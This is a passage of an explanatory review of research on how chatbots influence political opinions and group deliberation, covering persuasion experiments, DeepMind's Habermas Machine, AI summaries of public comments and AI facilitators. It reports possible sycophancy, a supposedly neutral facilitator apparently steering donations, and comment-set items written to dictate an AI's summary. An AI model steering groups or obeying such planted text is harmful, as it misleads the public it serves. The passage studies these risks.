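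Llama 3, the model that leaned furthest towards Biden, had the least effect on Trump's supporters, some of whom complained about its bias. It had the most effect on undecided people. Potter and colleagues could not say which feature of the conversations caused the shift. The models might have swayed people by giving slanted answers or by telling them things about Biden's record that they hadn't known.

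*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* isolates the effect of telling a model to argue for a side by testing the same models with and without that instruction. A team at New York University Abu Dhabi asked 1,523 Americans whether they supported proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Before answering on most of these topics, participants talked for three minutes with a model that the team had chosen because it leaned left or right on the issue. The team told the model to argue for its side in some conversations, and only to stay on topic and behave naturally in others.

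The models that behaved naturally had no detectable effect. Participants were 0.2 points less likely to end up on the side the model favoured, with a margin of error of roughly two points. Telling the model to argue for the side it favoured added 10.6 points. Participants who talked to a different model, which was told to present both sides, gave much the same answers as those who had no conversation.

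This conflicts with Potter and colleagues' result less than it seems to. They also found an effect of about two points, but they used a finer scale that could register a move from 50 to 54. The Abu Dhabi team recorded only "support" or "oppose", and only after the conversation. The models differed too; Potter and colleagues used ones from 2024. In one conversation, an ordinary chatbot's political lean appears to move people far less than instructing a chatbot to persuade them does. For comparison, the Abu Dhabi team cites research in which the average campaign advertisement moved voting intentions by 0.8 to 2.3 points. Nobody yet knows whether small effects build up when people consult the same chatbot every week.

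The average opinion can also stay the same while many people change their minds, if half of them move each way. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 9 of the 29 people who talked to a balanced chatbot changed their opinion, as did 16 of the 27 whose chatbot always disagreed with them. The study was small, and some people would have changed their answers without any chatbot.

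### Do chatbots change minds the way deliberation does?

To judge whether an influence is good or bad, researchers need something to compare it with. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes using deliberative polls, in which participants get balanced briefings, hear from competing experts and discuss the issue in small groups. People who disagree about a tax can still agree that this is a fair way to change one's mind about it. Participants hear from opponents and tend to learn facts, and those who change their views mostly do so for reasons they accept. If chatbots change opinions in the same direction as deliberation does, that is some evidence that their influence is healthy.

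The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. They recruited 4,088 Americans to talk to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters of the participants discussed a set of these proposals, and the rest talked about travel. The researchers gave the models few instructions beyond acting as a discussion partner.

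About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. Support for the proposals tended to move in the same direction after the chatbot conversations as it did in the deliberative polls. This held separately for questions about AI (*p* = 0.01) and for questions about voting, energy, taxes and benefits (*p* = 0.02). People who had talked about travel showed no such pattern, so just using a chatbot or answering the questions twice doesn't explain it.

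These results are compatible with the Abu Dhabi team's finding of no effect, because the two studies measured different things. The Abu Dhabi team tested whether people moved towards the side a model favoured, on issues such as gun control that most Americans have already thought about. Hewitt and colleagues counted movement in any direction after conversations of about ten minutes, often on less familiar questions such as ranked-choice voting. An ordinary chatbot could teach people enough to change their minds about a voting system without persuading them to adopt its position on gun control.

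### How good is the deliberative standard?

Two sets of opinion changes can be strongly correlated and still differ in size and even in direction. Suppose support for three proposals moved by +0.6, +0.2 and −0.2 points in a deliberative poll, and by +0.9, +0.5 and +0.1 after people talked to a chatbot. The correlation is perfect, but the chatbot moved support for every proposal 0.3 points further upward than the poll did, and the third proposal gained support instead of losing it. A developer could therefore do well on this measure with a chatbot that made people too agreeable. Checking individual proposals as well can reveal this problem, and Hewitt and colleagues recommend doing so when the differences are large.

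Similar changes can also have different causes. Many proposals sound attractive until someone mentions the cost, so a chatbot might lower support just by mentioning it, without the exchange of reasons that happens in a group. The models' training data may have included reports of the earlier polls. The experts who wrote the polls' briefings could also share some of the models' assumptions, in which case the agreement would partly reflect a common slant. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can choose briefing material with complete impartiality. They found no reliable differences in how the six models changed people's views, which could mean that the models all gave the same good information or all left out the same considerations.

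Half of the 12 topics, and more than half of the proposals, concerned chatbots themselves, such as how human-like they should be and whether they should give sources. The travel conversations show that merely using a chatbot didn't produce the same changes, but they can't show whether a chatbot gives a fair account of how people should regulate chatbots. The evidence from the other six topics is more relevant to a town meeting, though the researchers left out immigration and other issues on which the facts had changed since the polls.

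The chatbot conversations also differed from the deliberative polls in that they showed no sign of bringing people's opinions closer together. In the polls, the standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After the chatbot conversations it rose by about 0.1, though that could be due to chance, since the increase was not significantly larger than the one among people who talked about travel (*p* = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and did not shrink after the chatbot conversations.

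Deliberation and a chatbot can shift average opinion equally even if one narrows disagreement and the other widens it. If two people rate a proposal 2 and 8, and deliberation moves the first to 4, the average rises from 5 to 6 and the gap narrows from six points to four. If a chatbot instead moves the second to 10, the average also rises to 6, but the gap widens to eight. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might explain the difference, since a chatbot may contradict people less than a political opponent would, but they did not test this. Convergence isn't always a good sign, because people can understand each other perfectly and still want different things.

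The researchers don't want developers to train models to match the polls, because an old poll may be out of date and a chatbot might draw on information that the people polled never heard. But they see a large difference between a model and the polls as a reason to investigate, especially if the chatbot's influence would benefit the company that made it.

### Learning or slant?

An AI's influence looks like slant when its direction depends on the model's instructions, whatever the subject. In the Abu Dhabi experiment, models told to argue the conservative side made people more likely to give a conservative answer, and models told to argue the liberal side made them less likely to, on the same proposals. The evidence about gun control was the same in both conversations, so it can't explain both shifts. Likewise, the value of education can't explain why Democrats in Fisher and colleagues' budget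 task gave it less money when they got the conservative version of the model.

A model instructed to persuade doesn't always mislead people. DiGiuseppe and Robison's model was told to persuade, but someone who stopped believing that tax cuts pay for themselves had probably learned something, because the researchers had chosen that conclusion based on the evidence for it. The case is less clear for topics such as rent control, where people may accept the economists' forecast and still want to protect existing tenants.

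Influence looks more like learning when the claims behind it are accurate and people keep their new opinion after hearing the best reply from the other side. Most of these experiments measured opinions straight after a conversation with one chatbot, before participants heard any reply. A council could ask residents for their views after they read the chatbot's answer, and again after they read responses from supporters and opponents of the closure. If the chatbot had left out something important, many residents would change their minds again.

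The council should include some unfamiliar questions in this test, such as how delivery permits would work. Most residents already have an opinion about closing the main street, and a few paragraphs from an ordinary chatbot may not change it. They have more to learn about delivery permits, but they are also less likely to notice what the chatbot's answer leaves out.

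## Can an AI write a fair statement of what a group thinks?

Once residents have formed opinions about closing the main street, someone has to summarise them for the council. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, built the best-known system for this job, the Habermas Machine. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, *Science*, October 2024).

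### How the Habermas Machine works

The system copies a mediator who meets each party privately, so the members of a group never talk to one another. One question takes about 15 minutes:

1. About five members each spend five minutes writing down their opinion, in 65 words on average.
2. A language model drafts 16 candidate statements from these opinions.
3. A smaller model predicts how each member would rank the candidates.
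4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats the process to get several winners.
5. The members rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's favourite.
6. Each member privately criticises the favourite. The system drafts revised statements using the criticisms, and the members rank those too.
7. Each member chooses between the best original statement and the best revision.

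DeepMind trained the drafting model, a version of its Chinchilla model, on well-rated statements from earlier sessions with 2,473 people. The predicting model learned from the rankings people gave in such sessions. It gives each statement *x* a score *r*(*x*) for each member, and the probability that the member prefers *x* to *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*))))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. The members see only statements that have won a simulated election. If the model wrongly predicts that they would dislike a compromise, they never get to vote for it.

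### What the voting rule decides

Suppose the system drafts three statements about the main street: residents want it closed (A), residents want a trial closure (B), and residents want a lower speed limit (C). Three members rank the statements A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A.

If the rule compares the statements in pairs, A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so A wins even though two of the five members put it last. If the rule instead gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third, B wins with 7 points, while A gets 6 and C gets 2.

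Both results are valid. Pairwise voting chooses A because three members rank it first, while the points count chooses B because it also includes how low the others rank A. A rule that protected the least satisfied member would also choose B, because nobody ranks it last. Stray's rule of maximum equal approval would need approval ratings instead of rankings.

The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which always picks a candidate that beats every other one in pairs, so it would choose A. DeepMind had a good reason to use this method. A language model that writes all the candidates may repeat itself, and near copies don't affect the Schulze result as they can a points count. Suppose the model also drafts a light rewording of A, which every member ranks just below the original. With four statements and points of 3, 2, 1 and 0, A now gets 11 points and B gets 9, so the points winner changes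 from B to A even though no one has changed their mind. The drawback of the Schulze method is that three members can outvote two who strongly object.

### Better than a human mediator?

To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. The mediators had some training in writing group statements and could earn a bonus if the group preferred theirs. In each round, the other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the AI, and they preferred the AI's 56% of the time.

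That is a modest lead over amateurs, and the experiment didn't include professional mediators. The AI's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105 for the human mediators' statements, and length affected people's ratings. But group members still agreed more with the AI's statements after the researchers controlled for length. The AI also wrote its statements in seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes.

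This comparison left out the criticism and revision stage, which the researchers tested separately. In three other sets of groups, totalling 1,692 people, members chose the revised statement over the original 64 to 68% of the time. To check whether members favoured the revision only because they had put more work in by then, the researchers ran a further experiment in which the system revised some statements without the criticisms. Groups ranked those lower than revisions that used the criticisms.

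### Did people think the AI was more neutral?

Later writers often say the Habermas Machine seemed more neutral than people. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, wrote in a Communications of the ACM article, *Computation and Deliberation*, that participants tended to see the AI's statements as more neutral and less biased. *Agora* (2026) reports that participants often preferred the AI's statements for "perceived impartiality", and *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that these statements scored higher on fairness.

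In their 2024 paper, Tessler and colleagues asked 155 people from outside the groups to rate the statements. They found no statistical difference between the AI's and the humans' statements in whether they summarised the opinions fairly, included the minority view or were polarising. The abstract and one-page summary could give readers a different impression. In the abstract, the researchers wrote that participants rated the AI's statements as more "unbiased", and in the summary that outside judges rated them higher for "perceived fairness".

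The outside raters did find the AI's statements clearer, more informative, more logical and better at capturing the majority's view. They also thought the statements were less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion, which is one thing people mean by "unbiased" and an advantage over a mediator who has a view about the street. But a statement can be free of the writer's opinion and still omit the views of the two members who disagreed. With 155 raters, the study could also have missed a small difference in fairness in either direction.

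Sætra fears that people who consider an AI neutral will examine its statements less critically. Repeating the claim that AI is neutral could encourage this, since participants in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment were easier to persuade when they had not been warned of bias.

### Did the groups end up closer together?

The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of members for and against a proposal. If four of five members support it and one opposes it, agreement is 80 − 20, or 60 points. Groups' agreement rose by about eight points on average after they used the Habermas Machine. In a group of five, agreement rises by 40 points when one member switches from the minority to the majority, so the average effect is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

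Agreement did not rise in 75 groups whose members read and rated one another's opinions without any mediation, so seeing what other people think was not enough. But the researchers found a similar increase in rounds where a human mediator's statement had beaten the AI's. The benefit may come from having a statement that members can accept, whoever writes it.

People reported no change in their views in 60% of rounds and said they had moved closer to the group in 30%. Yet in two thirds of rounds they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written at the start. Perhaps some of them just thought the AI had made their case better than they had.

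### How much weight did minorities get?

A system that maximises approval might please the majority and ignore everyone else. To check, the researchers used software that turns a text into a list of 768 numbers, and placed each opinion and statement on a line running from "No, I disagree" to "Yes, I agree". They then estimated the weight *w* in

position of statement = *w* × minority position + (1 − *w*) × majority position

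On average, minorities made up 29% of the members, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29. In the revised statements, the weight rose to 0.36. If the majority stood at +1 and the minority at −1, this increase would move the statement from +0.42 to +0.28. The weight probably rose because people in the minority criticised the first statement and the system responded.

This is good evidence that the statements did not ignore dissenters, but it concerns only how far a text leans towards yes or no. A statement could move towards the minority by adding "some residents have concerns" without mentioning that a disabled man needs to park outside the pharmacy. The measure is also imprecise, since the positions it gave to people's written opinions correlated at 0.64 with the positions those people reported.

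On balance, members' opinions moved towards the majority, which grew in 29 to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20 to 26%. This shift could be fair, because the majority may have had better arguments. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that groups moved further towards the majority when more of the statements they saw leaned that way.

### A virtual citizens' assembly

The researchers also ran an online assembly of 200 people who matched the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and social class. Over three weekly sessions in spring 2023, small groups all discussed the same nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39% to 51%. Support may also have risen for encouraging national pride, raising the minimum wage and reaching net zero emissions, but the evidence was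 weaker. Opinions on Brexit did not change.

When separate groups move in the same direction, each may have found the same good reasons, or their shared AI mediator may have pushed them all. Tessler and colleagues tested whether groups shifted more towards "agree" when more of their statements leaned towards "agree", and found no clear link (*p* = 0.15). They concluded that bias in the AI did not cause the shifts.

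The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. It compared groups, so it would have missed a slant that the model gave equally to every group's statements. It also couldn't detect a missing fact. The assembly had no expert testimony, and the system doesn't check what members write, so a group with the wrong traffic figures could endorse a statement that repeats them.

### What later studies have added

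The Habermas Machine is an old system, built on a model from 2022. Researchers have since reanalysed its data and designed alternatives, but these studies did not repeat the comparison with human mediators, so the 56% figure still comes only from the original experiment.

One suspicion was that the AI won approval by being vague. Everyone can endorse "Residents care about the future of the town". Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested this with a team that included Michiel Bakker, one of the system's creators. They measured how much people would disagree about what a statement allows in particular cases. If *x* is the average judgement that it allows a case, from 0 to 1, the disagreement about that case is

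*d* = 4*x*(1 − *x*)

*d* is 0 when everyone gives the same clear answer and 1 when they split evenly. If nine of ten readers thought a statement about the street would allow delivery vans at noon, *d* would be 0.36. The ambiguity score is the average of *d* over many cases.

The researchers used language models in place of human readers to score the vagueness of about 70 of the Habermas Machine's statements on each of eight topics. When statements were vaguer, fewer members strongly agreed and more were neutral or agreed slightly, while the number who disagreed hardly changed. Vagueness seems to have weakened support without winning over opponents, which counts against the suspicion that vague statements gain more agreement. However, the result is only a correlation, and in a check on university speech policies, the models' scores had a correlation of just 0.48 with scores from real people.

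Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, argue that a fair vote on finished statements comes too late, because the model has already chosen which compromises to draft. Their method applies a fairness rule during the writing. A separate copy of a model represents each member, based on that member's written opinion. As the system adds each fragment of text, it keeps the few unfinished versions that best suit the least satisfied member.

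They scored each statement using the copy of the model that gave it the lowest probability. Lower scores are better because they mean that copy found the statement more probable. Their best method averaged 2.87, compared with 15.69 for the original Habermas Machine statements. But they used only three discussions, and the same small model wrote their statements and scored them, which put statements from another model at a disadvantage. No group members judged the results, so the study shows that a developer can aim for the least satisfied member, but not that this member would notice an improvement.

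*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. A model combined statements that had support on both sides, keeping participants' own words and phrases where it could. Language experts reviewed the drafts, and the team revised them until a group representing all sides considered them fair.

### Is this deliberation at all?

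Critics say that the Habermas Machine finds wording people will accept and that its makers mistake this for deliberation. Sætra thinks deliberation also involves building trust and respect by confronting people who disagree. The 2024 study didn't measure whether members came to understand or respect their opponents. The machine's name is also disputed, and *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted deliberation steered towards consensus.

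Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, adds that the design hides political choices. A language model generated the candidate questions and the researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments, so the model and the researchers together set the agenda. He also points out that Google benefits when the public sees AI as good for society. This is a reason to want independent researchers to repeat the study, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

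He also complains that people become secondary, because they write and rate opinions in private while the machine brings them together. *Habermolt* (2026) reduces people's role further. It treats the time people spend reading and writing as the remaining obstacle to mass deliberation, and has AI representatives deliberate for them. Some evidence suggests that people would mind. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), participants felt heard when they could express themselves and see how the process had used their contributions. Those who could do neither described the process as hollow.

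Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement need not express a single view. Members may endorse it as a fair record of a disagreement they have come to accept. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests statements of the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which could set the agenda for a later debate or vote. The defenders also point out that in-person meetings are expensive and small, and that confident speakers take up most of the time. They accept that private mediation loses body language and the chance to form relationships, and recommend using it only as part of a larger process.

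The critics are right that approving a text is different from deliberating. The experiments show that people will endorse what the AI writes, but they provide little evidence about whether members learned to see the dispute from the other side. This matters much less if a town uses the statement to open a meeting than if it uses the statement to replace one. The criticism about hidden choices applies in both cases, because a town that adopts the system also adopts a rule that lets three members overrule two, and most residents would never know there was another option.

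### Summaries of public comments

In a group of five, each member can see whether the statement includes her point and can complain if it doesn't. A summary of a thousand comments is harder to check. American federal agencies face this problem regularly because they must invite public comments on proposed regulations and respond to the significant ones.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 language models summarise large numbers of opinions. The researchers had 4,500 people write an opinion and rate a summary, including how well it represented them, and used the ratings to train a scoring model. They then collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, and asked the writers whether their view differed from most Americans'.

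Every model's summaries represented these self-declared minorities less well than everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was as large as 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. The researchers also used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, and found average gaps of 0.03 and 0.04. For randomly chosen groups of the same size, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so the size of the minority groups doesn't explain the result.

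The two kinds of minority hardly overlapped. People who thought they were in the minority often sounded unsure of themselves but held fairly common views. The software picked out rarer remarks, such as one from someone who uses AI to help brew kombucha. A summary can fairly leave out that remark, but a model that drops rare remarks may also drop an important one, such as the only letter about parking outside the pharmacy.

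The gaps are small, and the scoring model is imperfect, since its scores correlate at about 0.48 with people's ratings. It might give hesitant or unusual opinions low scores whatever the summary contains. Still, people who want more AI in public consultation take the problem seriously. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) calls for techniques that represent diverse views without turning them into a false consensus.

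These findings seem to conflict with those for the Habermas Machine, which gave minorities slightly more than their share of weight. The criticism stage may explain part of the difference. The machine's first statements gave minorities only proportional weight, which increased after members criticised the statements. The summarising models worked in a single pass, without feedback. The studies also measured different things, since a summary can give a minority's position the right weight and still omit its reasons.

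Models may also favour certain kinds of argument. *DOCKET* (2026) compared comments that language models and people wrote on American regulations. About 60% of the models' claims concerned procedure, compared with 16% of people's, and only 0.8% of the models' claims drew on personal experience. The paper argues that a model summarising a hundred thousand comments would favour the same arguments, so the agency would read what a typical lawyer thinks. This is an inference, because writing a comment is a different task from summarising other people's. If it is right, a summary of the street consultation might report that the council gave too little notice but leave out the woman who described pushing a wheelchair through traffic.

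Large consultations also attract people who want to manipulate them. The test material in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) includes contributions that cite overwhelming poll results for a proposal and say opposing views need not be considered. A clerk would probably recognise this as an attempt to dictate the summary. Tessler and colleagues assume that participants contribute in good faith, which is a safer assumption for five paid volunteers than for a trade association with money at stake.

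Counting supporters and opponents correctly doesn't guarantee a fair summary either. *When Models Disagree* (2026) found that models that scored similarly at identifying commenters' positions produced materially different themes from the same comments. Two summaries could both report that 60% of residents oppose the closure, but one could present the dispute as being about parking and the other as being about distrust in the council. The councillors would probably respond to the first with more parking spaces and to the second with a public meeting.

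## What happens when an AI joins a live group discussion?

An AI facilitator is harder for a group to check than a drafted statement, which the group can read and reject, because the facilitator joins in while people are still making up their minds. In most experiments, groups with an AI bring up more information or a wider range of arguments, but they don't reliably agree more, and their members don't speak more equally. In one experiment, the AI also seems to have changed how much money a charity received.

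### Dividing real money

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind asked 879 people to help divide $7,200 among nine charities. Participants met by text chat in groups of three for three rounds, each covering three of the charities. In each round, members privately proposed a split, talked as a group for five minutes, and then privately chose a final split. Groups that agreed more had more influence over where the money went.

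One experiment compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. Its 204 participants talked with each model in turn, and the researchers told each model only to help the group reach consensus on an exact split.

The other experiment compared two sets of instructions for an AI facilitator, Gemini. Its 675 participants had one round without a facilitator and two with Gemini. One set had Gemini act as a summariser, recapping what people had said and pointing out common themes. The other, which the researchers called "principles-based", had it act as a troubleshooter, speaking up when it detected one of six problems, such as a member who stayed quiet or an agreement that nobody had justified. Both sets called Gemini neutral and told it not to introduce ideas of its own.

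The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (disagreement within the group / disagreement expected by chance)

They converted this to a score of 75α + 25, so a group whose members gave identical answers scored 100 and a group that agreed no more than chance scored 25.

| Average per round | No facilitator | Summariser | Troubleshooter |
|---|---|---|---|
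| Agreement before discussion | 88.7 | 87.6 | 87.9 |
| Agreement after discussion | 95.9 | 96.1 | 95.0 |
| Messages from the three members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality between members (variance in messages) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Agreement rose by about 7 points without a facilitator, 8.5 with the summariser and 7 with the troubleshooter. Chance could easily explain these differences. But the experiment could hardly have found a benefit, because at least half of the discussions without a facilitator ended in complete agreement, and even a perfect facilitator could have added only about four points to the average.

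The result is therefore weak evidence about bitter disputes, such as one over a street closure, where people start far apart and have something to lose. Five minutes also gives a facilitator little time to help. Parisi and colleagues left out human facilitators because few people would hire one for a five-minute chat, so the experiment can't show whether a person would have done better.

### How the facilitator changed the allocations

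An AI facilitator can change what a group chooses without changing how much its members agree. The share of money that groups gave to the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower with the troubleshooter, and 3.8 points lower with the summariser, than in groups without a facilitator.

Parisi and colleagues suggest that Gemini caused this by repeating people's proposals. Hearing a number can anchor people's own estimates, pulling them towards it even if there is little reason to take it seriously. An unusual proposal may also sound more legitimate when a facilitator restates it.

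Suppose three members want to give a charity 30%, 30% and nothing, for an average of 20%. If the facilitator keeps mentioning the zero and the other two members move a quarter of the way towards it, they end up at 22.5% and the average falls to 15%. If the facilitator instead keeps mentioning the 30% and the third member moves a quarter of the way up, the average rises to 22.5%. In both cases the facilitator repeats only what someone in the group has said.

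In one transcript, a member wanted to give two animal charities 40% each and an orphans' charity 20%, while another had given the orphans nothing. Gemini mentioned giving the animal charities 50% each and the orphans nothing in five messages, and everyone accepted that split. Gemini also asked whether anyone wanted to keep something for the orphans. All three members had preferred animals from the start, so they might have reached the same result without Gemini.

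GPT-5 mini influenced one discussion more directly. It offered three sample splits before anyone had stated a view, which its instructions didn't forbid. Later, one member wanted 20% for rainforests and 40% for aid to Sudan, but the model swapped the two numbers, so the compromise it calculated gave Sudan 45% instead of about 52%. Time ran out before anyone could correct the error.

The evidence for steering is weaker than the evidence on agreement, because the researchers had not planned this analysis. They compared nine charities under two kinds of facilitator, so they had 18 chances to find a difference. The fall for the Global Fund for Women was large enough (*p* < 0.001) that chance would rarely produce it in 18 comparisons. However, members of a group usually chose almost the same final split. If the test counted them as three independent people, it exaggerated the evidence. In the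 extreme case where all three always gave the same answer, a *p*-value of 0.001 should have been about 0.06.

There is also reason to doubt that anchoring was the main cause. The troubleshooter had a larger estimated effect than the summariser, whose job was to restate what people had said, though the difference could be due to chance. Anchoring could also explain why this charity lost money only if most of the unusual proposals Gemini repeated were low. Parisi and colleagues found that allocations changed more for charities that people disagreed about, which fits their explanation, but they didn't test it by having a facilitator repeat proposals in some groups and not in others.

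Alternatively, the facilitator may have made people think. The troubleshooter often asked groups to justify their choices, and free eye surgery is easier to justify than investment in women-led organisations, which one participant in an unaided group called "too vague". This would still be steering, because the AI's presence changed the decision, but some people would consider it an improvement.

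The reward for agreement may have made groups easier to steer, since it gave members a reason to accept any exact split someone proposed. Residents who care about their street would probably resist more. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a facilitator told to be neutral can still change a result than it is of the effect's size or direction.

### Adding what a group leaves out

An AI could raise arguments nobody has mentioned instead of repeating what people have said. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, tested this in two experiments with 1,786 and 2,611 people. Groups of four or five spent ten minutes discussing whether to use AI in health care. The researchers had surveyed 66 experts to compile a list of arguments for and against. After two, five and eight minutes, a language model checked which arguments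 the group had missed, and a bot called Alex introduced one at random.

Groups without the bot mentioned an average of 14.7 different arguments in one experiment and 15.4 in the other. Groups with the bot averaged 16.2 in the first and between 16.2 and 17.4 in the second. The bot had the largest effect when labelled a moderator. Telling people it was an AI made no significant difference.

The gain was at most two arguments per group, and the bot had introduced three. Vuk and colleagues counted an argument if a participant responded to it, so the whole gain could have come from participants responding to the bot's arguments. That would still be useful if, for example, the bot mentioned deliveries at a meeting where everyone had forgotten them. But the experiment doesn't show that hearing a new argument led people to think of more arguments themselves.

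A bot that picks at random from the listed arguments a group hasn't mentioned favours the side the group has neglected. Suppose the list has ten arguments for closing a street and ten against, and the residents have mentioned eight of those for closure and two of those against. Eight of the ten missing arguments are then against closure, so the bot has an 80% chance of picking one of them. This may be a good way to correct a one-sided discussion, but it gives a lot of influence to whoever writes the list, especially if they pad out the arguments for a side that has few good ones.

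*Consensus or Diversity?* (Xia, Wang and colleagues) compared an AI that adds missing views with one that looks for common ground. The 16 participants, students at Delft University of Technology, discussed compulsory energy improvements to homes and more wind farms in the North Sea. Every few minutes the chat paused for a message from the AI. In some sessions the AI introduced a type of person missing from the group, based on a survey of over 12,000 Dutch people, and argued from that person's point of view. In the others it summarised the discussion and suggested compromises.

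When the AI looked for common ground, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned. In one of these, three of the four members had opposed the policy from the start. When the AI added missing views instead, most groups moved towards the middle. The difference makes sense because a summary of a lopsided discussion mostly repeats the majority's arguments. If a meeting about the main street attracts mainly drivers, for example, an AI that looks for common ground will mostly report what drivers agree on, such as parking.

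But four groups are far too few to establish the effect, and the researchers call their findings descriptive. No session ran without an AI for comparison, so the two groups that became more extreme might have done so anyway. Like-minded people often move further in the direction they already lean when they talk to each other.

An AI can also join the group as a participant. Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026), in *AI-human hybrid conversations*, had 221 students post in online discussions over four days. Without AI, 63% of participants received no reply. This fell to 27% when ordinary AI participants joined, and to 21% when the AI participants had human-like backgrounds. The AI's own replies may explain much of the fall.

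The average similarity between the students' own posts also fell, from 0.40 to about 0.30, although the AI's contributions tend to be more uniform than people's. The experiment had only nine discussions, so one unusually varied discussion could have affected the average.

### Reflecting before the meeting

A town could also use AI to prepare residents and then leave them to talk among themselves. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring people on Medicaid to work or study, or letting the police use live facial recognition in public.

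Participants first read a short briefing. Some then spent seven minutes with a chatbot that helped them examine their own views, some answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Everyone then joined a ten-minute text discussion with no AI present.

The chatbot had strict neutrality rules. It couldn't argue for or against the policy, praise or criticise the person's position, or try to make that position less extreme. It could mention a competing consideration when that seemed helpful, but it couldn't invent counterarguments just to challenge the person. Its replies were limited to two or three sentences. If someone asked for a fact, it suggested that they look it up.

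Discussions scored higher after the chatbot than after the video on an index of giving reasons, responding respectfully to counterarguments and looking for compromise. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the typical video group. Answering the questions in writing produced no detectable improvement. The chatbot's benefit came from groups whose members disagreed about the policy, which is encouraging for disputes like a street closure.

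Google's Gemma 4 both ran the chatbot and produced the scores, so people who had just talked to it might have picked up phrases that it rates highly. The scores agreed well with those from a second Google model and with human checks of 108 messages, but people didn't score all of the discussions.

The chatbot doesn't seem to have steered opinions overall. From start to finish, people's ratings of the policy changed by an average of 0.73 points on a seven-point scale with the chatbot, 0.76 with the writing exercise and 0.79 with the video. The direction of change didn't differ between the three either. The chatbot mainly affected when people changed their minds. About 30% changed their rating while talking to it, compared with 17% of those who watched the video. The video watchers' ratings then changed more during the group discussion.

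Li and colleagues rightly add that even a carefully designed chatbot could steer people on other subjects. Their results also apply only to a chatbot with these particular rules, and an ordinary chatbot that answers questions and recommends policies might have different effects.

These experiments mostly test one kind of help at a time. In *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, Jäske, Kulha and colleagues describe an experiment with about 400 Finnish university students that separately varies whether AI helps people learn about a subject and whether it combines their viewpoints. This design could show whether a town gets more from one kind of help or the other, or needs both.

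### Finding the right answer

More arguments and more polite disagreement don't guarantee a better decision, so researchers need questions with a right answer to find out whether AI helps groups judge correctly. Psychologists often use a *hidden profile*, a task in which each member has only part of the information and the group must combine it to see which option is best. Groups tend to do badly on these tasks because they spend too much time discussing what everyone already knows.

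In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues asked 281 groups of five to choose one of three imaginary cities to host a sporting event. With one point added for each advantage and one subtracted for each disadvantage, the best city, Eldoron, scored 6 and Myloria scored 2. But the researchers distributed the facts so that Myloria looked best to every member.

Some groups had no help, some saw a message reminding them to share information, some had a human facilitator, and some had GPT-4o. The human facilitators were ordinary participants, not professionals. Neither they nor GPT-4o had any information about the cities.

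Groups with GPT-4o as facilitator mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than unaided groups did, and two and a half more than groups with a human facilitator. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the GPT-4o groups, compared with 39% of unaided groups and 47% of groups with a human facilitator. One likely reason is that GPT-4o addressed people by name in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators.

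The extra facts didn't improve the decisions. Eldoron, the correct choice, won in 31% of unaided groups, 30% of those with a human and 23% of those with GPT-4o, and these differences could be due to chance. Many groups had heard enough to choose correctly. If the GPT-4o groups had added up the advantages and disadvantages they mentioned, 63% would have picked Eldoron. Their choices were almost twice as strongly linked to information about Myloria as to information about Eldoron, perhaps because everyone had started by preferring Myloria.

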